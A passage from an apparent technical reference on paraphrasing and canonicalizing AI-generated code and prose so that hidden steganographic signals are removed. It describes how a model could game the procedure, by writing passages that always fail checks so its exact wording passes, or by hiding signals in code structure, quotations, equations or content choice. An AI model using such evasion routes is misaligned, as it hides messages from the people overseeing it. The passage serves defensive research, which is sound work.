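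3. Have a paraphraser reword the prose, with instructions to use every placeholder exactly once and to keep the certainty of each claim.
4. Put the exact parts back and check both kinds of content.

Names appear in both the code and the prose, so the program that renames them must update both. If it changes `gap` to `v3` in the code, a sentence about `gap` must refer to `v3` too. The operator can delete code comments or have the paraphraser reword them with the rest of the prose. Rewording keeps the explanations but risks turning "may be negative" into "is negative".

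In the passage about composite numbers at the start of this reference, placeholders would have protected the bound on d, the loop condition and the timing. The paraphraser could still have left out the condition `1 < a ≤ b`, but a count of the placeholders would have revealed the omission. It could also have replaced the median with an average or dropped the hedge, and only a check of the prose would have found those errors.

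The check for code is stronger than the check for prose. For code, the operator can compare syntax trees, allowing for the new names, and use differential fuzzing if any rule changed the structure. For prose, the best available check is to have a model compare the versions claim by claim, to see whether each supports the other and whether either sounds more certain. These models' judgments match those of people or purpose-built parsers only moderately well, so some errors will get through.

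The operator also has to decide what to do when a passage repeatedly fails a check. Sending the original would preserve its meaning, but a model could learn to write passages that always fail, and so get its exact wording through to the receiver. Withholding the passage or having a person rewrite it would be safer.

None of these studies tests the whole procedure. A useful trial would plant known signals in the layout, names, structure and prose of the same documents, then compare canonicalization, free rewording and the two together. For each method, it would measure how well a trained decoder recovers the signals, how often programs and claims change, and how accurately another model can use the result. It should also include a sender that knows the procedure and can adapt to it.

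Such a sender would probably put signals in whatever the procedure leaves unchanged: the structure of the code, the text in quotation marks, the form of the equations and the choice of what to say. An operator who also wanted to remove structural signals could have a model rewrite the code and accept only versions that pass fuzz testing. Judging by the watermark studies, this would remove some of those signals but not reliably all of them. It would also bring back the risk of changing the code's behaviour, which canonicalization largely avoids.
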